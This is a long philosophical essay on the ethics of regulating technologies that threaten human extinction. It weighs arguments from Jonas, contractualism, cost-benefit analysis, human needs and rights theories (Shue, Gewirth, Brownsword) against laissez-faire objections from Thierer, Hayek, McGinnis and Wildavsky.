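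In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas wrote that the existence of humanity must never become "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in *technology philosophy and faith*, Claremont Review of Books). His rule forbids anyone to gamble with humanity's existence, however large the possible gain, though a person may still risk their own savings on a business.

Jonas's reason in the 1972 essay is that human beings are the "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". Only beings who can recognise obligations can have any, so if humanity disappears, morality disappears from the world. The duty to preserve humanity therefore doesn't depend on how well future people will live. Jonas thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. He admitted that such a duty needed a basis in metaphysics.

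Jonas's argument, as Tiarsmith (2013) reconstructs it in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, starts from the claim that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Even someone who denies this and recommends freedom from all purposes is making that freedom a purpose. Jonas then argued that whatever is good in itself ought to exist, and that anyone with power over it has a duty to preserve it. Human beings have this capacity in its highest form because they can choose their own ends. Technology has now given people power over humanity's survival, so they have a duty to ensure it.

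Tiarsmith finds this argument untenable. The capacity to have purposes makes evil possible as well as good, since a torturer has purposes too, so its existence cannot establish what ought to be. The argument may also prove too much. On Jonas's account, every living thing has its own survival as a purpose, so people would have a duty to preserve every weed and mosquito in their power. Jonas could reply that human purposes rank higher, but he never worked out how to settle conflicts between purposes.

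Tiarsmith still thinks the conclusion is true. In his view, nobody can hold that a moral principle has supreme authority and be indifferent to whether anyone will exist to follow it. This is less compelling than it looks, because someone can believe that people must always keep their promises without believing that people must continue to make promises.

The word "never" makes Jonas's rule against staking humanity hard for a regulator to apply. If any chance of extinction counts as staking humanity, the rule forbids both a dangerous experiment and a ban that might leave people defenceless against a plague. Jonas's advice to give more weight to pessimistic forecasts doesn't help when the forecasts for both choices are grim. If only serious chances count, a regulator needs to know how serious a chance must be, and Jonas's reasons for the rule don't supply a figure.

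### If only actual people count

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On Scanlon's test, a person must be able to object on her own behalf, and someone who never exists has no life for extinction to make worse. The loss of civilisation gives no one a personal complaint, except to the extent that it distresses people who are alive.

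Extinction would therefore wrong no one if it happened because people freely and painlessly chose not to have children. Critics reply that contractualism itself does not rule out possible people having a claim to exist. Granting them this claim would help defenders of regulation, but it seems to imply that a couple who decide against a third child owe that child a justification.

Tiarsmith raises a different problem for John Rawls's theory of justice between generations. A generation that leaves its descendants a ruined planet wrongs them. But if it ruins the planet so thoroughly that no descendants are born, there is nobody left to wrong, and it seems to have escaped its duty by doing something worse. Finneron-Burns can answer that anyone who did this would also kill or terrify people already alive. This answer covers every technology that regulators have reason to fear, but it doesn't apply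 to a slow poison that made everyone sterile without their noticing, unless losing the chance to have children counts as a harm to the living, as it surely does for those who want them.

Most of the case for regulation holds even without counting future people. Eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand saves 800,000 of their lives in expectation, somewhat fewer than die on the world's roads in a year. Finneron-Burns couldn't use this total, because contractualists do not add up different people's complaints, and each person's own risk falls by only one in ten thousand. But governments routinely add up small risks to many people when they decide whether a crash barrier or a clean-air rule is worth the money.

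### What a cost-benefit analyst would pay

Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary methods of American regulators to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They rely mainly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent for a decade. The average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

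They propose a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
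- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the analyst discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes the programme worth $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the analyst uses the Department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

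The weakest figure here is the estimated cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates the claim but gives no new evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the programme fails the test if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the programme would have to remove more than half of the total risk to achieve a cut of 0.1 percentage points.

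Their figures also concern catastrophe rather than extinction. Ord estimates that a full-scale nuclear war this century is fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. Much of the benefit therefore comes from preventing disasters that humanity would survive. This is no objection to the programme, but it means $646 billion is not the price of avoiding extinction.

A bigger limit for anyone who wants to restrict a technology is that the programme consists mostly of spending. Shulman and Thornley say that very cautious regulation goes beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports, because it might deprive people of new goods and cures. A ban that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would pass their test only if it cost Americans less than $646 billion, including the value of the lost cures. Some bans would easily meet that condition, but a ban on all advanced AI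 might not, given the benefits that AI's supporters expect.

Shulman and Thornley accept this limit because they think that arguments from future generations prove too much. A government that followed them would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. Others add that such an ethics does not reflect what most people believe. Shulman and Thornley also expect the additional spending to achieve little, because each protective measure makes the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance reduce the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but early detection that halves the second then removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

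A government could give some weight to the distant future if its citizens cared about it. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, their government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Future generations would then count for as much as present citizens want them to, which is democratic but will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Parfit.

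### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Bostrom's method has the awkward result that even a extremely improbable danger matters if the possible loss is large enough. With 10⁵⁸ future lives at stake, a chance of one in 10⁵⁰ that a new product leads to extinction counts the same as 100 million certain deaths. A regulator would have to ban a new washing powder if somebody could describe any way, however far-fetched, that it could cause extinction. Bostrom himself illustrated the general problem in a 2009 dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a large enough reward.

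Identifying where this reasoning goes wrong is harder than it seems. Suppose a doctor can save a million lives for certain, or take a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion. The gamble looks better. So does a further gamble that multiplies the lives by a thousand again, at 99 per cent of the previous chance. After 2,000 such steps, the doctor has about two chances in a billion of saving anyone. Anyone who thinks she should have saved the million must either say which step was a mistake or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

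One way to avoid the conclusion that a tiny extinction risk could justify banning washing powder is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, though small risks from many developers still add up. Another is to hold that additional lives matter less and less as their number grows, so that the value of the future has a ceiling. This would seem odd to people above the ceiling, whose lives would be as good as anyone's. Both responses are more attractive than accepting the ban, and both leave intact the case for regulating larger risks, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction.

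The argument from present lives largely avoids the problem, because it covers at most eight billion deaths. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which no sensible regulator would weigh against a useful product. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion is still open to doubts about bad estimates, since nobody can measure a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points any more than one of a millionth of a point. It is also more fragile than Bostrom's, because an error of a factor of two would reverse it on their cautious assumptions, whereas Bostrom's totals are so large that such an error would make no difference.

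### Whether the future would be good

Bostrom's sum also assumes that future lives will be worth living on the whole. Mogensen doubts that anyone is entitled to much confidence about this. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which Mogensen observes is far short of saying that they will. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because every life contains suffering, though he condemns killing anyone to bring this about. Todd May points to the torment that people inflict on animals and expect to go on inflicting.

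Large numbers make this doubt more serious. With 10¹⁶ future lives, a shift in the average life from slightly good to slightly bad turns an overwhelming case for survival into an equally overwhelming case against it. Anyone who counts future lives must therefore judge whether those lives will be good on average. Jonas does not have to make this judgment, because his duty holds even if the future is unhappy.

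Doubts about future people do not change the interests of living people. A woman who wants to see her daughter grow up has a reason not to be killed, whatever the next million years are like. The objection about animals, however, also applies to living people, because they too eat animals from factory farms. If that harm outweighs the good in human lives, a calculation that includes animals would count against saving people from any disaster, even a house fire. Most people would conclude that such calculations need a limit, such as a right not to be killed.

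Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, goes further than Mogensen and doubts that anything has positive value, which is why he calls extinction a "purported" disaster. He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on that doubt. A driver may go a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, but may not endanger pedestrians merely to make somebody's pleasure more intense. The added pleasure is a pure benefit, meaning that it relieves nothing bad. Creating a happy person who would otherwise never have existed may also be a pure benefit, and if so, it cannot justify exposing others to a risk of extreme suffering. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

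Knutsson's view restricts other means of preventing extinction more than it restricts regulation. Large settlements in space might protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, but they could also multiply the number of beings who suffer. A treaty that slows an arms race would reduce both dangers, so Knutsson could support it.

Knutsson's doubt about positive value threatens the argument from present lives only if extinction would be instantaneous. If nothing in life is good, a painless and unexpected death deprives nobody of anything, and the 800,000 expected lives lose much of their weight. Few people believe this about their own deaths. Real pandemics, famines and wars would also cause terrible suffering before they killed everyone, and Knutsson gives more weight than most to preventing such suffering.

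## The argument from human needs

The argument from human needs is based on living people's interest in staying alive, which they have however good or bad the distant future turns out to be. Survival is their most basic need because they must be alive to benefit from having their other needs met. On this argument, a state should protect its people's survival before it serves anyone's convenience or profit.

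### Needs and wants

In this argument, a person needs something if she will suffer serious harm without it, whatever she prefers. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and not an operation, yet need only the operation.

The political theorist Brian Barry doubted that needs have moral weight of their own. He argued that anyone who needs something needs it for a purpose, so only the purpose matters. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to give him one. In "Claims of Need" (1987), the philosopher David Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses. The arsonist's need is instrumental, and its weight depends on what he wants to do. A starving man's need for food is categorical, because "need" in this sense already includes the purpose of avoiding harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of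 a baby that needs a clean nappy, since nobody who knows what babies are would ask what the baby needs it for.

Wiggins reserved moral priority for what he called vital needs. Going without them causes grave harm, people cannot adapt to their absence, and almost nothing can replace them. Breathable air is a clear example.

David Braybrooke, in *Meeting Needs* (1987), asked what people must have to fill four ordinary roles: citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list includes food, water, companionship, education, a life-supporting relation to the environment and freedom from constant fear. As the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh explains, Braybrooke separated these "course-of-life" needs, which everyone has, from "adventitious" needs, which depend on a particular project. A virologist's need for a sample of a lethal virus is adventitious, but her neighbours' need to stay healthy is a course-of-life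 need.

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough named two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They used social science to identify what serves these needs everywhere, including clean water, health care, physical security and surroundings free of hazards. In her review of the book, also titled *A Theory of Human Need*, the philosopher Kate Soper argued that a list of needs abstract enough for everyone to accept gives policymakers little help, while one precise enough to help them can be accused of reflecting one culture's way of life. Her objection has less force against survival, which is both precise and almost universally valued. It has more force when regulators ask how much safety people need, since societies differ widely in the dangers they tolerate.

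### From needs to regulation

The simplest version of the argument starts from the claim that needs outrank preferences. People must survive for any of their other needs to be met, so a technology that could kill everyone threatens every need a person has. Most interests in developing technology freely, such as profit, curiosity and convenience, are preferences. The need for protection therefore outranks them, and the state may restrict the technology.

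The danger is also grave enough to create duties between strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible view is that only friends and relatives must meet a person's need for love or moral support, but anyone who can help has some obligation to do so when that person's life is at stake. A government could therefore owe protection to foreigners whom its laboratories endanger.

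Critics question whether needs always outrank preferences. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment that would improve their health. The equipment meets a need and the extension only a desire, yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment if the scholars would rather have the extension. Griffin's example is a reason not to override people's choices about their own lives. It doesn't justify letting a developer endanger other people, because they haven't chosen the developer's product over their safety.

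A more serious difficulty is that even if survival matters more than convenience, it doesn't follow that every increase in safety does. People cross busy roads to buy ice cream, accepting a tiny increase in their chance of dying for a small pleasure, and few of them are making a mistake.

It is also unclear whether people under threat have an unmet need. Those who may die in a future catastrophe are alive today, so their need for survival is currently met, just as a rested person's need for sleep is. Doyal and Gough can answer that people also need physical security, which they lack as soon as the danger exists. Colton (2023) supports a similar answer in *To Have a Need*, proposing that needing something means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way. On this view, a person can need protection from a disaster that never happens. But a less probable disaster should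 then create a weaker need, and a very weak need may not outrank a strong preference.

### Shue's basic rights

The American philosopher Henry Shue derived rights from needs in *Basic Rights* (1980). He defined a right as a justified demand that society guarantee people the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. A woman doesn't enjoy the right to vote if thugs can beat her on the way to the polling station, or if she is too weak from hunger to get there. Shue concluded that security and subsistence are basic rights, because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without them. Nickel reports in *Poverty and rights* that by subsistence Shue meant clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

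Shue held that people must give up their preferences, and if necessary their less basic rights, when others would otherwise be deprived of basic rights. A company's right to sell a product would therefore give way to other people's security. He also argued that a right to security requires more than people leaving one another alone. Even such "negative" rights depend on police, lawyers and courts, as a writer for Oxford University Press's blog explains. A right not to die in an engineered pandemic would likewise depend on laboratory inspectors.

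Thomas Pogge, another philosopher of global justice, offered a counterexample. Kidnappers beat and starve a man, who therefore has neither security nor subsistence, but he still enjoys his right not to lose his nationality arbitrarily. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right*, replies that the victim enjoys his nationality but doesn't enjoy it as a right. This seems correct on Shue's definition, since a captive could do little to contest a decision to revoke his nationality. *Henry Shue on Basic Rights* also defends Shue, arguing that Pogge and other recent critics misread him. The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because even if a kidnapped man can enjoy some rights, extinction would leave no one to enjoy any.

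The phrase "standard threats" is a bigger obstacle. Shue asked society to guard only against threats that are ordinary, serious and remediable. Human extinction would be serious, and a government might prevent it, but it is hardly ordinary. A defender of regulation could argue that nuclear war and pandemics are standard threats because governments already plan for them. It is harder to say this of a machine that nobody has built. Shue's later work on climate change, which sets out when to act without known probabilities, suits such cases better.

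Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's theory also requires a world government. Only such a government could guarantee everyone's subsistence, but its coercive power would undermine other rights the theory is supposed to protect. The same problem arises for protection from extinction, because a laboratory in one country can endanger people in all the others. Treaties might be enough, though, if states could verify each other's compliance.

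### Gewirth's principle of generic consistency

Shue's argument is addressed to people who already believe in some rights. Alan Gewirth wanted to convince those who believe in none. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts at all must accept that other people have rights, or else contradict herself. Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, restates the argument through an imaginary agent called Agnes. In outline it runs:

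1. Agnes acts for purposes that she has chosen.
2. Whatever her purposes are, she needs freedom and well-being to achieve them, and well-being includes staying alive.
3. Anyone who pursues an end must pursue the necessary means to it or give up the end. Agnes must therefore accept that she ought to defend her freedom and well-being against interference.
4. She must then consider that she has a right to them, which other people ought to respect.
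5. Her reason for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent. Every other agent can give the same reason, so she must accept that they have the right too.

Gewirth called the conclusion the principle of generic consistency. It requires all agents to respect everyone's rights to the "generic" conditions of action, which agents need for any purpose. Some of these conditions are more important than others. Life and mental stability are necessary for acting at all, whereas accurate information and further education help people to act successfully. Agnes may not exercise her rights in ways that deprive others of something more necessary than what she would lose by refraining. If she runs a laboratory, her neighbours' lives take priority over her freedom to do one particular experiment.

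The main objection is to the fourth step. Suppose Agnes and Brian are in the sea with one life jacket between them. Agnes needs the jacket and must want it. It doesn't follow that Brian would wrong her by taking it, and she can admit this while still trying to get it herself. Critics such as Kai Nielsen say that Gewirth confuses what an agent must have with what others ought to give her.

Beyleveld rejects this charge because he thinks Agnes must do more than notice that interference would harm her. As someone with purposes, she must also be opposed to it, and he thinks an agent with this attitude must think she has a right. But Agnes can oppose Brian's taking the jacket as a chess player opposes her opponent's moves, without thinking that he owes her anything.

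The fifth step depends on a related assumption. If Agnes ought to defend what she needs, consistency requires her to say that Brian ought to defend what he needs, which makes them rivals. The argument establishes a duty to Brian only if Agnes must also accept that she ought to defend what he needs. Beyleveld recognises that universalising must commit agents to this stronger claim, and he has offered several arguments that it does, but they haven't persuaded most philosophers.

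Beyleveld also has an easier argument for those who already believe that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states. Nobody can sincerely grant a person a right and deny her what she needs to exercise it, so anyone who accepts equal rights must also accept equal rights to life and the other conditions of action. This is enough for most debates about regulation, since few governments openly reject human equality. However, the duty in this argument rests on equality, and human needs determine only what it covers.

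### Brownsword's ranking of regulators' duties

Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London who has written several books with Beyleveld, applies similar ideas to the regulation of new technologies. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) gives priority to maintaining the essential conditions of human social existence, which he calls "the commons". He develops his ranking of regulators' duties in *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021). Regulators must first protect the commons, then respect the values that make a community what it is, such as the social solidarity that he thinks underlies Britain's National Health Service. Only after that may they balance the interests of researchers, companies, patients and others. A higher duty always overrides a lower one, however much is at stake in the lower one.

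The commons includes the natural environment and whatever else people need to stay alive. It also includes enough trust and predictability for people to make plans, and conditions in which they can form their own views about right and wrong. Values may vary between communities, but Brownsword regards the duty to maintain the commons as binding on regulators everywhere.

Brownsword developed the ranking because he was dissatisfied with ordinary balancing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, weighed pregnant women's interest in making informed choices against the interests of disabled people and future children, and recommended fairly strict limits on a new kind of prenatal test. Brownsword finds this reasonable, but says a much more permissive recommendation would have been just as reasonable. Balancing alone could not show which was better. That may be tolerable for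 prenatal tests, but a defender of regulation will not want humanity's survival to depend on which committee does the balancing.

Brownsword's ranking also explains why a small chance of extinction is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths, which is hard to explain by appealing to individual rights. Scattered deaths leave hospitals, farms and courts in working order, so the survivors can still meet their needs. Only the risk of extinction threatens the commons as a whole.

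He gives little guidance to a regulator facing such a danger. If the fear that intelligent machines might cause human extinction is well founded, he writes, communities must be "extremely careful about how far and how fast they go", which could mean anything from a safety standard to a ban. Regulators can use the ranking to decide which question to ask first, but they still need to know how much danger is too much.

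### When the technology also meets needs

The argument is strongest when a dangerous technology offers only convenience or profit. Medicines and energy sources are harder cases because they can also meet needs. If the hypothetical technology that saves 10,000 lives a year is a drug, the patients need it as urgently as anyone needs protection from it, and the rule that needs outrank preferences does not settle a conflict between needs.

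Brownsword's ranking does not resolve this conflict either. He counts treatment for the sick among the conditions of human existence, so a dangerous cure both serves and threatens those conditions, and he accepts that the ranking does not settle conflicts within a tier. In its report on genome editing, the Nuffield Council considered an extreme example, in which altering human genes might inadvertently cause extinction but might also save people who had ruined the conditions for their own existence.

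On Wiggins's account of vital needs, people may have a vital need for electricity, but not for a particular type of reactor if wind turbines would do. A regulator can therefore ask whether something safer would meet the same need. For the developer of a dangerous technology, it often would. But if a patient's disease has only one possible cure, nothing safer can meet her need, and she may die if the cure is banned or long delayed.

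When there is no substitute, a regulator might try to leave as few vital needs unmet as possible. The drug should then go ahead if the figures are reliable, because it would be expected to prevent somewhat more deaths than it caused. But this approach is no longer an alternative to comparing expected values, since needs only determine which losses are compared.

Protection from extinction could also require unlimited resources. Braybrooke faced this problem with medicine. As MacIntosh explains, technology that keeps dying patients alive threatens to use up the resources for every other need. Similarly, a state could always add another inspector or another sealed refuge. MacIntosh suggests that the need to be kept alive is no different in kind from the needs that people's projects create, and that everyone's legitimate needs limit what others may claim. Accepting this would stop survival from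 taking the whole budget, but it would also mean giving up the claim that survival comes first.

### Strict priority and small probabilities

Suppose making a new games console would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion, because it would slightly speed up the development of a more dangerous machine. The console meets no vital need, so if protecting survival has strict priority, the state must ban it. Nearly everything people do has some minute effect on the chance of extinction, so under this rule convenience and enjoyment would count only when two options were exactly equally safe.

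Bostrom's arithmetic led to a similar result about washing powder, but only because he counted future lives. Strict priority leads to such a result even if only people now alive count, because it holds that no amount of a lesser good can make up for any loss of a greater one. A ceiling on the value of the future would therefore help Bostrom avoid the result, but it would not help defenders of strict priority.

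A defender of strict priority could say that it applies only to serious threats. This is sensible, and Shue's restriction to standard threats is similar. But the defender then has to justify a threshold, and the idea of a need doesn't determine whether that should be a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

The philosopher Roger Crisp defends a more flexible rule, which gives a benefit more weight the needier its recipient is. A regulator who followed it might give the loss of a life a thousand times the weight of an ordinary loss. The 0.008 expected deaths from a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then count as much as eight ordinary losses, which millions of people's enjoyment of the console might outweigh. If the chance were one in a million, the expected deaths would count as much as eight million ordinary losses, and the enjoyment would almost certainly not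 outweigh them.

With finite weights, however, curing enough people's headaches would outweigh giving one patient a kidney transplant. Crisp tries to prevent this by setting trivial needs aside until people have dealt with the serious ones, but that restores the strict priority of serious needs over trivial ones. Regulators would again have to ban the console if avoiding a one-in-a-trillion danger counted as a serious need. A large but finite weight seems the better choice. It justifies stricter limits on luxuries than on medicines and lets regulators ignore the most far-fetched dangers.

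### People who never exist

Human needs give a good account of what people owe to later generations, provided those generations exist. Gough's theory, as the New Economics Foundation's *Basic human needs* (2014) presents it, starts from the premise that everyone, now and in the future, has certain basic needs. In *Climate change and sustainable welfare*, he argues that obligations to future people cannot rest on preferences, partly because nobody knows what those people will prefer, whereas it is safe to assume they will need clean water. Gough claims that no concept other than need can ground obligations across generations.

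People who are never born have no needs. One way to interpret distribution according to need is that people should reduce the total amount of unmet need as far as possible. On that interpretation, painless extinction would be a complete success, because it would leave no unmet needs. Needs theorists can reply that the duty is to meet people's needs, not to get rid of the people who have them. This reply explains why killing is wrong, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to bring new people into existence.

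The argument still covers most ways technology might cause extinction. Even a sudden, painless death deprives a living person of everything she needs, unless Epicurus was right that death is no harm. A poison that secretly made everyone sterile would deprive the living of parenthood, which is one of Braybrooke's four roles. Doyal and Gough also list safe child-bearing among the things people need.

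In the remaining case, a machine honestly persuades everyone not to have children. This too might cause suffering, because the last generation would grow old with no younger people to grow its food or nurse it through illness. A needs theorist could object to extinction on these grounds, but not if the machine also looked after the last survivors well. To object in that case, she would have to argue that the loss of future people, or of humanity itself, is bad.

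### Comparing the verdicts with those of the rights argument

A person can usually waive her rights. If all adults freely accepted a small risk of extinction in exchange for cheaper energy, the argument from rights would be much weaker, though children couldn't consent. An argument from needs would be less affected, because what a person needs doesn't depend on what she chooses. Critics worry that this could lead to paternalism. On Beyleveld's interpretation, Gewirth gives priority to choice, since a person may release others from their duties to protect her.

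The argument from rights also depends on someone imposing the risk. An asteroid violates nobody's rights, but it could leave just as many needs unmet as an engineered virus. Needs therefore give a government equally strong reasons to prevent both. They may even be a reason not to regulate a dangerous line of research, if that research offers the best protection from a natural plague.

The two arguments also treat the benefits of a technology differently. Hansson requires that everyone exposed to a risk gain an advantage, which could be income or entertainment. An argument from needs gives these benefits little weight against people's lives. It would justify stricter regulation of a profitable video generator than of a cancer drug that carried the same risk, even if everyone shared the profits.

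They disagree again about the life-saving drug, which Steigleder would forbid unless it also reduced some greater danger. A regulator who weighs vital needs on both sides would probably license the drug if no safer one worked, and would withdraw the licence as soon as a safer one became available.

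## The laissez-faire case against regulation

On the laissez-faire view, the state should hardly ever use licences or other prior restraints to stop developers before anyone has come to harm. Markets, liability and people's ability to adapt should deal with whatever goes wrong. Few who hold the view reject every restriction. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), calls this approach an "aspirational goal" and accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary. But he thinks supporters of regulation should give the public a much better case than they usually do. Arguments for the view concern liberty, what regulators can know, how people learn to be safe, and the drawbacks of restrictions.

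### Liberty and the burden of proof

Thierer's default rule is "innovation allowed", so anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance must show why. The philosopher Max More, who wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, also puts the burden of proof on the objector in *The Proactionary Principle*. The reverse rule would require inventors to prove that their machines will never hurt anyone, which is impossible even for a simple tool such as a kitchen knife.

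The presumption of liberty is attractive when people's choices mainly affect themselves. But people whom a technology might kill also want to be left alone. A man may dig on his own land without giving reasons until the digging threatens to bring down his neighbour's house. Both can then appeal to liberty, so the presumption doesn't favour either of them.

Even if the burden rests on the regulator, it may not be heavy. How much proof a decision needs depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that allowing a deadly technology would cost L and forbidding a harmless one would cost B. A regulator who thinks the technology is deadly with probability p should forbid it when:

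p × L > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + L)

If forbidding a harmless technology were as bad as allowing a deadly one, regulation would be justified only when the probability that the technology is deadly exceeds one half, which is roughly the standard in a civil trial. Criminal courts demand far more, because jailing an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. With extinction, failing to regulate is the much worse mistake, so the required probability is lower. If allowing the deadly technology would be 999 times as bad as forbidding the harmless one, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. Supporters of regulation can therefore accept the burden of proof. They still need evidence that the probability is that high, and a story about how a disaster might happen isn't enough.

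Thierer lists five features of a harm that might justify precaution: it is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but the danger from a technology that nobody has built is not immediate and may not be probable. However, Thierer gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as examples of justified precaution. A collector who owned a bazooka would most likely never fire it, but governments forbid him to own one because of the harm he could do if he did. High probability therefore can't be a necessary condition, and Thierer leaves it out when he states his test in prose.

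He does want a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits before any restriction, but such a comparison may be impossible for a new technology. A writer for Lawfare, an American website on law and security, objects that only the most radical libertarian could approve of waiting until someone has precisely quantified a catastrophic risk.

### What regulators cannot know

In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), the libertarian foundation FEE's extract from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek instead based the case for freedom chiefly on everyone's "inevitable ignorance" of much that affects their welfare. He thought there would be little case for liberty if some people were omniscient. A sympathetic critic at Econlib (2017) replies that the case would still be strong, so a defender of laissez-faire need not rely on ignorance alone.

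Hayek's argument suggests that no regulator can foresee what a technology will be good for. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The American government once feared that criminals would use encryption software to hide from the police, so it restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

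But developers are ignorant too. Letting many people experiment is a good way to find uses for a technology, because everyone else can copy one success, but a bad way to find out which experiments would kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first failure. If a thousand laboratories each run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

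A regulator also doesn't need to foresee every use of a technology to recognise a particular danger. Someone who wants to forbid the creation of mirror bacteria needs evidence that immune systems might fail against them, but doesn't need to predict how the rest of biology will develop. Hayek accepted rules of this kind. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that banning certain poisons, or requiring precautions in their use, was fully compatible with competition.

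In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the American legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators could not tell which lines of AI research threaten humanity, partly because the dangers are neither imminent nor probable, so their rules would hold back progress in AI. He also argues that a country that regulated alone might give rogue states an advantage, and that a treaty would not solve this because no country could reliably check what researchers were doing inside another. McGinnis would rather have governments subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which he says would also teach people more about the dangers.

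However, a government that can't tell which research is dangerous will also struggle to tell which research deserves the subsidy. McGinnis could answer that a wasted grant does less damage than a mistaken ban, though this isn't true if the grant speeds up something deadly. It is also hard to see how he can be confident that the dangers are improbable if nobody can identify the threatening lines of research and so count them. His claim that the dangers are not imminent dates from before the release of ChatGPT, and regulators have to reassess it as the systems improve.

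In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from much the same uncertainty but reach the opposite conclusion, that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause extinction, even though scientists disagree on the probability. Their evidence of danger is largely expert opinion, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Such opinion is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which research to stop.

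McGinnis's point about foreign rivals does not depend on what regulators know. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer similarly calls bans and pauses futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. One country's restraint may nevertheless reduce the danger. If two countries each run a programme with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, stopping one programme roughly halves the total risk. But stopping it achieves nothing if the other country takes over the abandoned work, and increases the risk if that country is more careless.

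### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people become safer mainly by making mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began, he attacked the demand for a guarantee that a new thing won't go wrong before anyone tries it. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Early models of a machine are unreliable, but users discover the faults and later models are safer. Fewer trials therefore leave more faults uncorrected.

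Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, which means recovering from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more wealth and general knowledge. They cite a calculation that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Safety rules that slow economic growth could therefore lead to more deaths.

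Critics of AI regulation still use this argument. An American Enterprise Institute article (AEI, 2024) cited Wildavsky against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The article objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

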